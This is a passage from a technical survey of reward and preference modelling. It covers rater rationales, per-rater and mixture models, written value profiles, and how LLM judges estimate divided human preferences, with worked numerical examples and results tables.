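| A new task, moving a puck to a goal | 54.7% | 55.3% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

Before the colours changed, all the models were right at least 84% of the time on the cube tasks. The label-only model's drop to 16.7% shows how completely it relied on colour when it worked from images, even though the task description mentioned the larger cube.

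Learning the reason as an extra target helped little, which suggests that most of the gain comes from restricting the rest of the score. Removing that restriction cut the strict version's average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%. Just and colleagues' loss has no such restriction, so although it rewards a model for explaining the label well, the score can still depend on length or any other feature that correlates with winning.

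The strict version isn't always best. With four training tasks, it scored 86.0% at pulling a cube with swapped colours, below the 90.7% for labels alone. It also did worse than the relaxed version when background colour was the misleading feature and different comparisons had different reasons. Hwang and colleagues explain that the strict rule can penalise real differences that the stated reason leaves out. In the brevity example, some raters choose B because it is thorough, despite knowing about its error. Applying the strict rule to their reason would teach the model that the error doesn't matter.

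Developers may not need a reason for every label. The strict version scored 78.3% at picking up the right cube when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, compared with 82.0% when every comparison had one. Using sixteen wordings of the reason raised its score to 86.7%. But every simulated reason was true, whereas human raters sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

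### Matching human reasons more closely

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested whether a model whose reasons look more like people's also predicts better. It used an older kind of rationale, the words that people highlight in a text. One part of the model selects words from the text, and the other predicts the label from those words. Human highlights can be used to train the first part, but the finished model predicts using only the words it selects itself.

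| Dataset | Match with human highlights, untrained → trained on them | Label accuracy, untrained → trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 22.2 → 46.5 | 67.2% → 67.0% |
| FEVER, fact checking | 22.6 → 68.4 | 88.3% → 90.7% |
| e-SNLI, natural language inference | 40.6 → 58.7 | 88.9% → 87.8% |

The F1 score measures how closely the words the model selected match the words people highlighted. It combines the share of selected words that were highlighted with the share of highlighted words that were selected. F1 rose sharply on every dataset, but accuracy rose only on FEVER.

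Some highlighted words matter more than others. On MultiRC, giving a model only the human highlights instead of the full text made it more accurate, but deleting about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated this advantage. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Training a model to match the highlights word by word penalizes missing words and extra words equally.

Some human highlights were also unhelpful. The model answered 26% of the MultiRC examples incorrectly when it saw only the highlighted text, though it had answered 27% of these correctly from the full text. Letting the second part read the full text with the important words marked worked better. Combined with whole-sentence selection and a heavier penalty for omissions, this raised accuracy on MultiRC to 71.2%, compared with 68.1% for an ordinary model that ignored highlights. That was the best of 72 combinations,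 so some of the gain may be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a developer has to measure the quality of the reasons separately from the accuracy of the labels. Because these tasks have correct answers, it does not show how highlights affect predictions of divided opinion.

### When valid raters give opposite reasons

The simulated raters in the ReCouPLe experiments all wanted the same thing on a given task. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer the large red box "because it is larger" and 40% prefer the small blue one "because it is smaller". Both reasons are about size, and neither group has made a mistake.

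ReCouPLe would split the score in the same way for both groups, even if the language model represented "smaller" as the exact opposite of "larger". Replacing ψ with −ψ leaves φ_along unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The reason tells the model which feature matters, and the label tells it which way. With a weight w for size, the average loss along the reason is

−0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

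The average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when σ(w) = 0.6, or w ≈ 0.41. The model then correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer the larger box whatever its colour, and the reasons have helped by ruling out colour. But the score describes a mild preference for large boxes that nobody has. Clearer reasons cannot reduce the loss any further, while a model that knew each person's taste could bring it close to zero.

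Just and colleagues' loss has the same limit. Their model can learn to write "because it is larger" when told that the large box won, and "because it is smaller" when told that the small box won. The two reasons don't conflict, because each follows a different label. The score comes from the first term of the loss, which still uses a 60–40 mixture of labels with no information about who chose.

Reasons about different features can also make the model underestimate a preference that everyone shares. Suppose half the raters choose a large red box over a small blue one for its size, and the other half choose the small blue one for its colour. Everyone would then prefer a large blue box to a small red one. Under ReCouPLe's strict rule, the first group's reason pushes the weight for colour towards zero, and the second group's reason pushes the weight for size towards zero. If the two losses count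 equally and the limit on the total score is left out, the weights settle at about 0.22 for size and −0.22 for redness. The model then gives the large blue box only a 61% chance of being preferred to the small red one.

To represent both groups, the score has to depend on the rater as well as the responses. One way to do this, which Hwang and colleagues did not test, might be to use a different θ for each rater in ReCouPLe's formula. The score along the reason is (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ), where φ·ψ measures the feature and ψ·θ sets how much it counts and in which direction. With separate θs, ψ·θ could be positive for someone who wants a large box and negative for someone who wants a small one. Both raters' labels would then help the model learn to recognise size, without cancelling out.

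## Modelling raters separately

A preference model needs an input that describes the rater in order to predict different labels for different raters. This input is the value type v in the rater-conditioned factorisation, and developers have represented it as anything from a few numbers to a written description.

| What represents the rater | Probability that she prefers A to B | What a new rater supplies |
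|---|---|---|
| Weights w on a few scoring functions | Σₖ wₖ σ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) | A statement of what she wants, or some labels |
| A learned vector z | σ(s(A, z) − s(B, z)) | A few labels |
| Personal weights w on shared features φ | σ(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)) | About 10 to 30 labels |
| A written value profile v | p(y given x and v), from a language model | Some past ratings, or her own description |

### When knowing the rater helps

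Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant that gives everyone A leaves 49% unhappy, while one that knows who is asking could satisfy everyone.

Modelling raters separately can also fail to improve the choice of response. In the brevity example, raters who value brevity choose A 90% of the time, and raters who value thoroughness choose it 50% of the time. Giving everyone A satisfies 74% of raters, and an assistant that knew each rater's type couldn't satisfy more, because neither type usually prefers B. Knowing the type would still improve the predicted probabilities, lowering the average loss from 0.57 to 0.47.

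### A mixture of scoring functions

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several Bradley–Terry scoring functions on pooled labels without rater identifiers. A small network called a router sets the weight of each function based on the prompt. A penalty discourages putting all the weight on one function.

The team proves that when groups of raters differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has a loss that training cannot remove and that grows with the differences between groups. But part of this loss comes from not knowing which group a rater belongs to. In the brevity example, a mixture that lacks this information also has an average loss of at least 0.57. It may also be impossible to identify the groups from pooled labels.

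In a second stage, the router learns from labelled pairs that come with a statement of what the user wants. For each pair, the procedure updates the weights by

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability the function gave to the recorded label)^(1/τ)

where τ controls how strongly one label counts. With τ at 1, this is Bayes' rule. If two functions start with equal weights and gave the recorded label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the statement, so a new user can describe what she wants without labelling anything.

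The team used 50 labelled pairs for each quality a user might care about. The HelpSteer2 dataset covers five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and the RPR dataset covers nine, such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo, using the user's statement | 78.3% | 82.2% |
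| MiCRo's functions, weighted using 16 test labels per quality | 78.8% | 89.7% |

On RPR, most of the gain over a single score came from having several functions. Labels were also more useful than a statement for choosing among them.

Shen and colleagues simulated the groups in this experiment from separate ratings of each quality, as if one rater cared only about humour and another only about rigour. They also removed training pairs in which the same response was rated higher on every quality. The results show that a mixture can separate conflicting criteria in pooled data, but real raters combine criteria and may be harder to separate.

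### A learned vector for each rater

Instead of choosing among a few groups, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, place each rater in a continuous space. A network called an encoder reads several of her labelled pairs and outputs q, a probability distribution over vectors that might describe her. Training maximises, on average over raters,

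E[log p(y|x, z)] − KL(q(z | her labels) ‖ p(z))

This is the same kind of bound that *RationalRewards* uses, with the vector z in place of the rationale. The second term penalises q for differing from p(z), the distribution assumed before seeing any labels, so the encoder should produce a confident estimate of z only when the labels provide enough evidence for it.

A new rater supplies a few labels, and the encoder produces her distribution without retraining. If the distribution is still wide, the developer can ask her about the comparisons most likely to narrow it. In simulations, choosing questions this way reduced the number needed to adapt to a user.

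The model may learn a range of 20 points for one rater's personal scores and 2 for another's. If developers used these scores to train an assistant, the first rater would have far more influence on it. To address this, the team bounds the scores using a model of pairwise comparisons.

Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. But neither a developer nor the rater can read the vector to find out what the rater values.

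### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler formula:

score for rater h = w_h · φ(x, response)

All raters share the features φ, and w_h records how much rater h likes or dislikes each one. The model learns the features and the training raters' weights together from labels with rater identifiers. To adapt to a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only that rater's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

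The team tested this on 500 simulated new raters, who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each rater, the model predicted that rater's choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either, which suggests that the features capture differences between raters only if training distinguishes raters from the start.

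These simulated raters suited the method because their preferences really were weighted sums of features. In a test that matched the conditions of an earlier evaluation of variational preference learning as closely as possible, the feature model scored 61.6%, against the reported 61.5%, which is no evidence that either method is better.

#### More raters or more labels each

The paper also bounds the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss on the whole population. With m raters who each supply n labels, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

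(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's labels, and B is the variance between raters' average losses, both after scaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1. More labels per rater reduce the effect of W but not of B. In an invented example with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence, a budget of 10,000 labels gives these bounds:

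| Raters | Labels from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Under the bound, the best design is to collect one label from each of as many raters as possible. But the bound describes how reliably the training loss indicates performance on new people, and one label is too few to estimate a rater's own weights. A developer who wants to personalise still needs several labels from each rater, and should then prefer many raters who each give several labels to a few who each give very many.

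### Written value profiles

A value profile is a description in ordinary language of the values that seem to explain a person's ratings. It might list "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, infer and test profiles as follows:

1. Divide each rater's past ratings at random into two sets, with at least two ratings in each.
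2. Give the first set to a language model, the encoder, with instructions to describe the rater's values.
3. Give the profile and a question from the second set to another language model, the decoder, which predicts the rater's answer.
4. Train the decoder on half of the raters and test it on the other half.

The encoder is given instructions but no training, partly to keep the profiles readable. Joint training could teach the two models a code that people cannot read. For a new rater, the encoder writes a profile from her past ratings. She could also write or correct the profile herself, though the experiments did not test this.

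#### How much a profile keeps

A profile can leave out information that was in the ratings. To measure the loss, the team trained separate decoders with no information about the rater, with her profile, and with the ratings that the encoder had used. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is

(loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with ratings)

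If the three losses were 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, the profile would keep 0.07/0.10 = 70% of the improvement. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered US political opinions, hate speech, the safety of chatbot conversations and moral judgements. This percentage is a share of an improvement that may itself be small, not the share of a rater's answers that the profile predicts.

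In the moral-judgement dataset, the team treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, rather than each person. PRISM was the only dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. It had about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 people, or fewer than six each, and gave much noisier results. The evidence for profiles is therefore weakest on the task for which a developer would use a preference model.

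The quality of the encoder matters too. Profiles from two smaller Gemma models improved predictions on three of the large datasets but not on the chatbot safety ratings.

#### Whether the words matter

A decoder could respond to accidental features of a profile, such as its length. To test this, the team took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. For example, when the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, a profile that stressed individual liberty led to a 92% probability of "moral", and one that stressed the collective good led to a 94% probability of "immoral". Gemini matched the pairs correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% on the other datasets.

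So another language model can usually recognise that the predictions follow from the words. The test does not show that the profiles describe the raters correctly, or that the raters would recognise themselves in them.

The decoder's probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability occurred about 70% of the time. Calibration matters when a developer estimates the share of raters who would give each answer by averaging predictions over profiles that represent the population. The team used 100 profiles per question to predict how often two raters would agree. The predictions correlated positively with observed agreement on all three datasets, but explained less than a fifth of the variation. Many questions had only about five raters, so the observed agreement was itself imprecise.

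#### Profile clusters and demographic groups

On most datasets, profiles predicted ratings better than all the available demographic information combined. Political opinions were the exception, because the demographic questions included party and ideology. Using profiles and demographics together usually gave the best predictions, so each contained information the other lacked.

The team also sorted raters into a few clusters, each described by one profile. They started with 100 profiles and calculated how well the decoder predicted each rater's past ratings under each one. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater was assigned to the best-fitting profile. New raters are assigned to clusters in the same way. Unlike methods that compare raters' labels directly, this one doesn't require raters to have judged any of the same items.

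Two clusters kept 60% of the useful information for the chatbot safety ratings and 51% for political opinions. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles on both. Clusters kept less for hate speech and moral judgements, so the differences between raters there may not reduce to a few types.

| Dataset | Profile clusters | Best single demographic grouping, which they outperformed |
|---|---|---|
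| Chatbot safety | 2 | Country |
| Hate speech | 4 | Religiosity |
| Political opinions | 4 | Ideology |

In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) calls the clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. The comparison favours clusters in one respect, because the procedure assigns each rater to a cluster using her past answers, which demographic groupings don't use. The result shows that developers should use a rater's past answers when they have some, but not that values, rather than demographics, cause disagreement.

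The two kinds of grouping sometimes coincide. For political opinions, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, though the encoder was not given anyone's ideology. For chatbot safety, the clusters cut across every demographic group and differed mainly in how readily their members found a remark toxic.

### Learning a rater's reasons as well as her labels

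None of these four methods needs a rationale. If a rater's reasons are evidence about who she is, a model that learns them should represent her preferences more accurately.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether annotators show individual patterns in their labels and explanations. They used two datasets with four annotators each, one on natural language inference and one on whether two questions are paraphrases. A classifier had to identify which of the four annotators had produced a label and explanation, so chance accuracy was 25%.

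On the inference data, the classifier identified which of four annotators had written a response 41.9% of the time when it used an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the item, label and explanation together. Most of that vector reflected the item, since everyone who explains the same item mentions similar things. To reduce this, the team embedded the item and the response separately and kept only the part of the response vector at right angles to the item vector, the same kind of split that ReCouPLe uses. Accuracy rose to 56.5%, so a single response was still weak evidence of who wrote it. The team then averaged many responses from the same annotator, so that differences between items tended to cancel out. With groups of 50 responses, accuracy reached 96.4%.

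Annotators can be recognisable by their writing style rather than their values. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "might". When Chen and colleagues removed everything that a set of measured style features could predict, the annotators remained almost perfectly recognisable, so length and word choice do not fully explain the pattern. The team still interprets it as a mixture of how people reason and how they write.

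#### Imitating one annotator

The team next trained language models to imitate each annotator. Their method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), starts from a model fine-tuned on one person's labels and explanations. It then applies the DPO loss, with her response as preferred and another annotator's response to the same item as rejected. The rejected response is valid but less like hers. On the inference data, both responses have the same label, so the model has to learn from the difference in explanations.

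The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The middle column is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the intended annotator based on a group of generated responses. For the last column, a language model matched a single generated response to one of four human responses.

| Method | Correct labels | Recognised from a group | Recognised from one response |
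|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotator | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

CAPO made the imitation of raters' explanations more recognisable, but its label accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning across both datasets and both models tested. These results give a developer who only needs to predict preferences little reason to imitate a rater's explanations more closely.

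Written profiles did much worse in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in those of Sorensen and colleagues, who trained a decoder to use them. Chen and colleagues put the profile in the prompt of a small model without such training. Their tasks also involve interpreting sentences, where a description of a rater's habits may help less than a description of her values would on a moral question.

#### A large gain with an unclear cause

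*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses the same inference dataset. Its classifier combines a representation of the text with a learned vector for the annotator and her demographic details. One explainer then writes a reason from a text prompt, and a second, the "prefixed bridge", also receives the classifier's internal representation.

The paper reports a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged across the labels) of 92.3 with the first explainer and 93.9 with the second, compared with 70.5 for a classifier without explanations, and concludes that modelling explanations substantially improves prediction. This is hard to accept given the design it describes. The team froze the classifier while training the bridge, and the other explainer has no trainable connection to the classifier, so neither could pass on anything learned from the reasons. The baseline score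 also comes from an earlier paper. Differences in training or scoring are a more likely cause of the gap.

The explanations were moderately close in meaning to the annotators' own, scoring 53.4 out of 100 for the bridge and 51.0 for the prompted explainer. One explanation from the prompted explainer ended by listing the classifier's probabilities, which no annotator would have written. The test used only 50 items and four annotators, with no significance tests, so small differences between the explainers are weak evidence that one is better.

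### Fitting a common value and discarding the rest

A developer can also model raters separately in order to remove their differences. One proposal assumes that each response has a common value c and that each rater h adds a personal bias b:

P(h approves of the response) = σ(c(x, response) + b_h(x, response))

After training, the developer uses c as the reward and discards b. Separating c from b needs a further assumption, because adding one point to c and subtracting one from every rater's bias leaves the predictions unchanged. Requiring the biases to average zero fixes the split and makes c the average of the raters' scores.

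This is right when raters are trying to measure the same thing. If several doctors check whether a dose is safe and one approves almost everything, her leniency should not affect the answer. It is also right for habits that nobody would defend, such as choosing whichever response appears on the left, even when raters validly disagree about everything else.

Treating differences between raters as bias is wrong when the differences are the raters' values. In the brevity example, a 90% chance of choosing A means a score gap of 2.20 in A's favour, and a 50% chance means a gap of 0. The common gap is 0.6 × 2.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.32. The model then records the second group's liking for thoroughness as a bias of −1.32 against A and discards it. The common gap also fails to predict the share of raters who choose A, since σ(1.32) is 0.79 and the true share is 0.74.

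The developer cannot tell from labels alone whether b is a bias or a value, so she has to decide from the raters' role and other evidence. She can also split b into parts, for example by dropping an effect of position and keeping a taste for detail.

### What separate models cost

Most raters provide too little data to train a model of their own. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of added parameters for each of four raters, using hundreds of responses from each, so the data and storage required grow with the number of raters. When they instead trained one shared model that received only the rater's ID number, it distinguished the four much less well. Shared features and value profiles need less data from each rater because they reuse what the model has learned from others, but they represent a rater poorly if the training data included nobody similar.

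With little data, a model may fall back on stereotypes, especially if it is given demographic details. In the dataset that Sarumi and colleagues used, the only German was also the oldest annotator and the only one with a doctorate, so anything the model learned about Germans was based on one man. Profiles can also lead to stereotyping, because several sets of values may explain the same few ratings and, as Sorensen and colleagues warn, the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. A rater who marks two jokes as offensive could be objecting to blasphemy or to cruelty, and if her profile records the wrong objection, the model will mispredict her ratings on other subjects.

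Modelling every group also means modelling groups that want something harmful. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each scoring function on safety data and disabling any that favours responses people rejected as unsafe. Disabling a function overrules some raters, and the developer should record that they were overruled.

Privacy is harder to protect when the data include reasons. Removing personal details from the reasons does not hide a rater whose writing is recognisable, though picking one person out of thousands would be much harder than picking one out of four. Labels alone can also be revealing, since the profile clusters separated conservatives from liberals without any data on raters' politics. A written profile lets a stranger read such inferences easily, but it also lets the rater see and correct them. Storing only the rater's cluster would reveal less but be somewhat less accurate.

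## Inferring preferences from a rationale

A judge can get a sentence such as "A is short" from a rater explaining her label, from its own reasoning, or from a source with a stake in the verdict, such as the model that wrote response A. Even when the wording is identical, only the rater's sentence is evidence of what she values.

### A reason the rater wrote

In the brevity example, 60% of raters prize brevity and 40% prize thoroughness. Suppose a rater has labelled the pair and explained her choice, and the developer wants to predict what she will choose next. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she belongs to value type v:

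p(v | x, y, r) = p(v) p(r, y | x, v) / p(r, y | x)

The numerator is the fraction of raters of that type times the chance that one of them would give this label and reason. The denominator is the same product summed over all types. Raters who prize brevity answer "A, it is short" with probability 0.70 and the others with probability 0.05. After that answer, the chance that she prizes brevity is

0.60 × 0.70 / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.42 / 0.44 ≈ 0.95

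She then compares two new responses, both correct. Suppose raters who prefer brevity pick the shorter one with probability 0.9, and other raters pick it with probability 0.1. If p is the probability that she prefers brevity, the predicted probability that she picks the shorter response is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| What the developer knows about her | Chance that she prizes brevity | Chance that she picks the shorter new response |
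|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Label A | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| "A, it is short" | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| "A, it is correct" | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| "B, it is thorough" | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Two raters who both chose A can therefore get opposite forecasts. Most raters who value brevity mention it when they choose A, so a rater who mentions only correctness probably belongs to the other group, even though her label alone would suggest that she values brevity.

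Averaged over all raters, the loss on the new pair is 0.68 if the developer knows nothing about the rater, 0.62 with her label, and 0.53 with her label and reason. Adding the reason lowers the loss more than the label alone does here because the two groups explain their choices so differently. If raters who prize thoroughness wrote "A, it is short" 20% of the time instead of 5%, that answer would raise the probability that the rater prizes brevity only to 0.84, and the forecast would be 0.77. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of both what each type of rater chooses and how they explain it.

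Few experiments have tested whether human explanations help predict the same person's answers to other items. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) found that a few human explanations improved a language model's estimate of how a large group would label an item in natural language inference. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) then got comparable results with model-written explanations, using a few human labels to help choose among them. So the benefit probably doesn't come from information about the people who wrote the human explanations. The explanations may instead supply readings of the sentence that the model would otherwise have missed. A person's own explanation should have an advantage over a model's in predicting her answers to other items, but neither experiment tested this.

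### A reason the judge wrote

When a judge samples a rationale, it gains no new information about the rater. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain why treating the sample as evidence is a mistake. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that an opened box contains the prize. When the model has to pick a box without information about where the prize is, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although its chance of finding the prize is one half.

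A judge makes this mistake if it writes "it is short" and then treats the sentence as the rater's. Its probability that she values brevity rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and its forecast for the next pair rises from 0.58 to 0.86, though she has told it nothing. In effect, the judge is predicting the choices of a rater it made up, which is fine for a simulation but wrong for predicting a real person.

Averaging over many sampled answers removes the error, since 0.44 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.42 + 0.26 × 0.28 ≈ 0.58, but each additional sample takes more compute.

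#### Avoiding the cost of averaging

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge that rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. The team's benchmark had sampled several chains of reasoning for each critique and averaged the ratings, which took a lot of compute and introduced substantial sampling noise. They instead asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning, and averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the model's probability for it. This takes one pass through the model and gives the same rating every time.

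Qwen 3.6-27B's ranking error was only slightly higher in a single pass without reasoning (0.108) than when the team averaged three runs with reasoning (0.100). The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose errors were 0.065 and 0.050. Because the team couldn't access Opus's probabilities, they estimated its no-reasoning rating from eight samples.

Fine-tuning Qwen on expert ratings then closed about half of the gap to Opus on new critiques. The experts didn't have to write out model reasoning, which is much harder than giving a rating.

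The model was trained to predict an expert's rating, not a share of raters, so the training loss would need changing for raters who disagree. The loss rewards the model for placing its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating. Without the curve, a model could reach an average of 5 by giving half its probability to 1 and half to 9. That would be a poor prediction for one expert who gave a 5, but exactly right for raters split evenly between 1 and 9.

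The obvious replacement is the distribution of labels. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned judges to match the distribution of preferences in a target population. The judges' stated probabilities moved closer to the population's and depended less on the order of the responses. The judges did as well as before on tasks with objective answers.

### Whether reasoning first improves the prediction

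Language-model judges can favor one side almost every time when people are divided. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge preferred stories by reasoning models to stories by other models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them 55% of the time. Reasoning before the verdict might help a judge identify why people would disagree, or it might make the judge commit to one side sooner.

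Ni and colleagues found that ordinary chat models were better at estimating how raters split on divided items when the models reasoned first. They also tested whether models can predict which items will divide raters. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.14 for chat models without reasoning, 0.18 for chat models with reasoning, and 0.14 for the R1 models, which were trained to reason at length. Reasoning therefore helped the chat models slightly, but all the models did badly. The team also made the R1 models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", but this rarely made a significant difference.

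The team also trained two small models on human labels, but these did not learn to recognise divided pairs. On randomly chosen pairs, their predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the real disagreement. On the divided HelpSteer2 pairs, their estimates of the share of raters who preferred a given response were off by 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the best language model. But when five raters split three to two, a constant guess of 0.50 is off by only 0.10.

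Wang and colleagues measured models' squared error against the average human judgement on all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those on which people disagreed. When GPT-4o named the better response, its error was lowest without an explanation. Llama 3.1 8B's error was slightly lower with an explanation (0.126) than without one (0.135).

How a developer derives a score from an LLM judge's output can matter more than whether the judge writes an explanation. When GPT-4o scored each response separately without explanations, using its average score instead of its most likely score reduced the squared error from 0.145 to 0.097.

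Wang and colleagues also point out that an explanation written after the verdict will reflect only that verdict. They suggest having the judge write an explanation for each possible verdict.

#### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A model's prediction after reasoning depends on both the reasoning text and the model that reads it. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) separated the two using seven open reasoning models and three natural language inference datasets with 100 human labels per item. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 model-dataset pairs. In some of these, the model's top answer also became less accurate.

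The team then gave each model the reasoning the others had written, a method they call Cross-CoT (CoT stands for chain of thought). The table shows how much of the variation in the results came from the choice of text and how much from the choice of reading model. The rest came from neither alone.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the top answer: text | Distance from human distribution: text | Distance from human distribution: reading model |
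|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, three answers | 99.5% | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI, three answers | 98.6% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI, two answers | 99.4% | 15.2% | 76.9% |

The accuracy of the top answer depended almost entirely on the text, while the match with the human distribution depended mainly on the model reading it. Chen and colleagues conclude that long reasoning works well for choosing an answer but poorly for adjusting the probabilities of the alternatives.

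The percentages measure differences between texts, not the text's overall effect on those probabilities. If all seven models' reasoning had improved the match by the same large amount, the text would account for none of the variation. Reasoning from almost any of the models did bring almost any reader closer to the human distribution.

The text accounted for most of the variation in accuracy only near the end of the reasoning. On MNLI, its share was 38% after eight tenths of the reasoning, 65% after nine tenths and 99.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because the reasoning usually ends with an explicit conclusion, but they did not test reasoning with the conclusion removed. If they are right, a developer might get a better estimate of the rater share by stopping the judge just before it states its conclusion.

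Earlier work also found that models don't always follow the reasoning they are given. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024), larger models tended to keep their prior predictions on subjective tasks even when the worked examples in the prompt contained random reasoning. This is consistent with Cross-CoT because those examples concerned other items, while the reasoning in Cross-CoT was about the item in question and ended with an answer.

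#### Using the alternatives in the reasoning

A judge's reasoning can contain signs of disagreement that its final answer doesn't show. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models wrote longer reasoning about items on which people disagreed more. The correlation was strongest for Gemini 3, at 0.50. In 90 of 100 sampled reasoning chains, the model considered alternative scenarios. Yet even the combined answers of all the models matched the human distribution less closely than people's answers matched one another.

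*Threading the Needle* (2025) tries to recover this information by extracting statements for and against each answer from the reasoning. The supporting statements predicted people's choices better than the opposing ones. This makes sense if people choose an answer because they see something in its favour, without first ruling out every alternative.

Sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the best one works less well. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* on tasks where annotators disagree. Averaging predictions and taking a majority vote both consistently improved results, but selecting the best of several did not, although it helps in mathematics. In the brevity example, picking the best reason would mean siding with one group of raters.

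### A reason from an interested party

Suppose the model that wrote response A adds the comment "A is short" for the judge to read. A judge trained on raters' own reasons has seen that reason only with the label A, so it predicts A with certainty. But if the raters already knew that A was short, the comment doesn't change their preferences, and the share who prefer A is still 0.74.

The judge has confused seeing what a rater wrote with intervening to put words in front of her. Her values had no part in producing the comment, so the developer should not revise the estimate of them. Statisticians write do(r) for this kind of intervention. The probability of a label is then

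p(y | x, do(r)) = Σᵥ p(v) p(y | x, v, shown r)

The formula averages over value types using their original probabilities. Ortega and colleagues use the same correction for the boxes and get the correct answer, one half. In the brevity example, the weights stay at 0.60 and 0.40 instead of becoming 0.95 and 0.05. If the comment has no effect on anyone's choice, the result is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74.

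Even with correct weights, a developer still needs the last factor, which is the label that a rater of type v gives after reading the comment. The raters' own rationales cannot supply it, because raters wrote them after choosing instead of reading them before. Everyone in either group who wrote "it is short" had chosen A, so a developer who used those records would get 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 = 1, the same wrong answer as before.

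Suppose the developer finds in an experiment that reading "A is short" raises the share who prefer A from 0.90 to 0.95 among raters who value brevity, and from 0.50 to 0.55 among the others. The prediction then depends on how the judge uses the comment.

| How the judge uses the comment | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|
| As a reason the rater wrote | 1.00 |
| With the experiment's results, but inferring her type from the comment | 0.93 |
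| With the experiment's results and the original mix of raters | 0.79 |

Real judges may give supplied text too much weight for other reasons. When Chen and colleagues inserted another model's reasoning as the reader's own, it largely determined the reader's top answer. A judge may be less easily led by a comment that it can attribute to someone else. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, before fine-tuning, Qwen gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered almost worthless, but to only 10% of equally weak human-written ones. Part of this difference may arise because judge models had helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset. After fine-tuning, Qwen gave none of the weak critiques such a high score.

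### Labels from raters who read the rationale

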